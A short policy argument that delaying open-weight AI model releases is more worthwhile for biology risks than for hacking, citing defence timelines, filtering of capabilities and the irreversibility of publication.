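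Delaying the release of open-weight models is probably more worthwhile for biology than for hacking. In hacking, a few extra months help mainly people who are already repairing their systems. Defenders also need the same skills as attackers, and a developer cannot filter those skills out, so Toner and her fellow critics have the better case on hacking. In biology, defences take longer to build, few people need the capability, and a developer can remove much of it and still publish a good model. Two more years would be enough to build vaccine factories and improve DNA screening, if governments used them. Wrongly delaying a model is also safer than wrongly allowing it, because governments can permit publication later but cannot withdraw a model once it is published.
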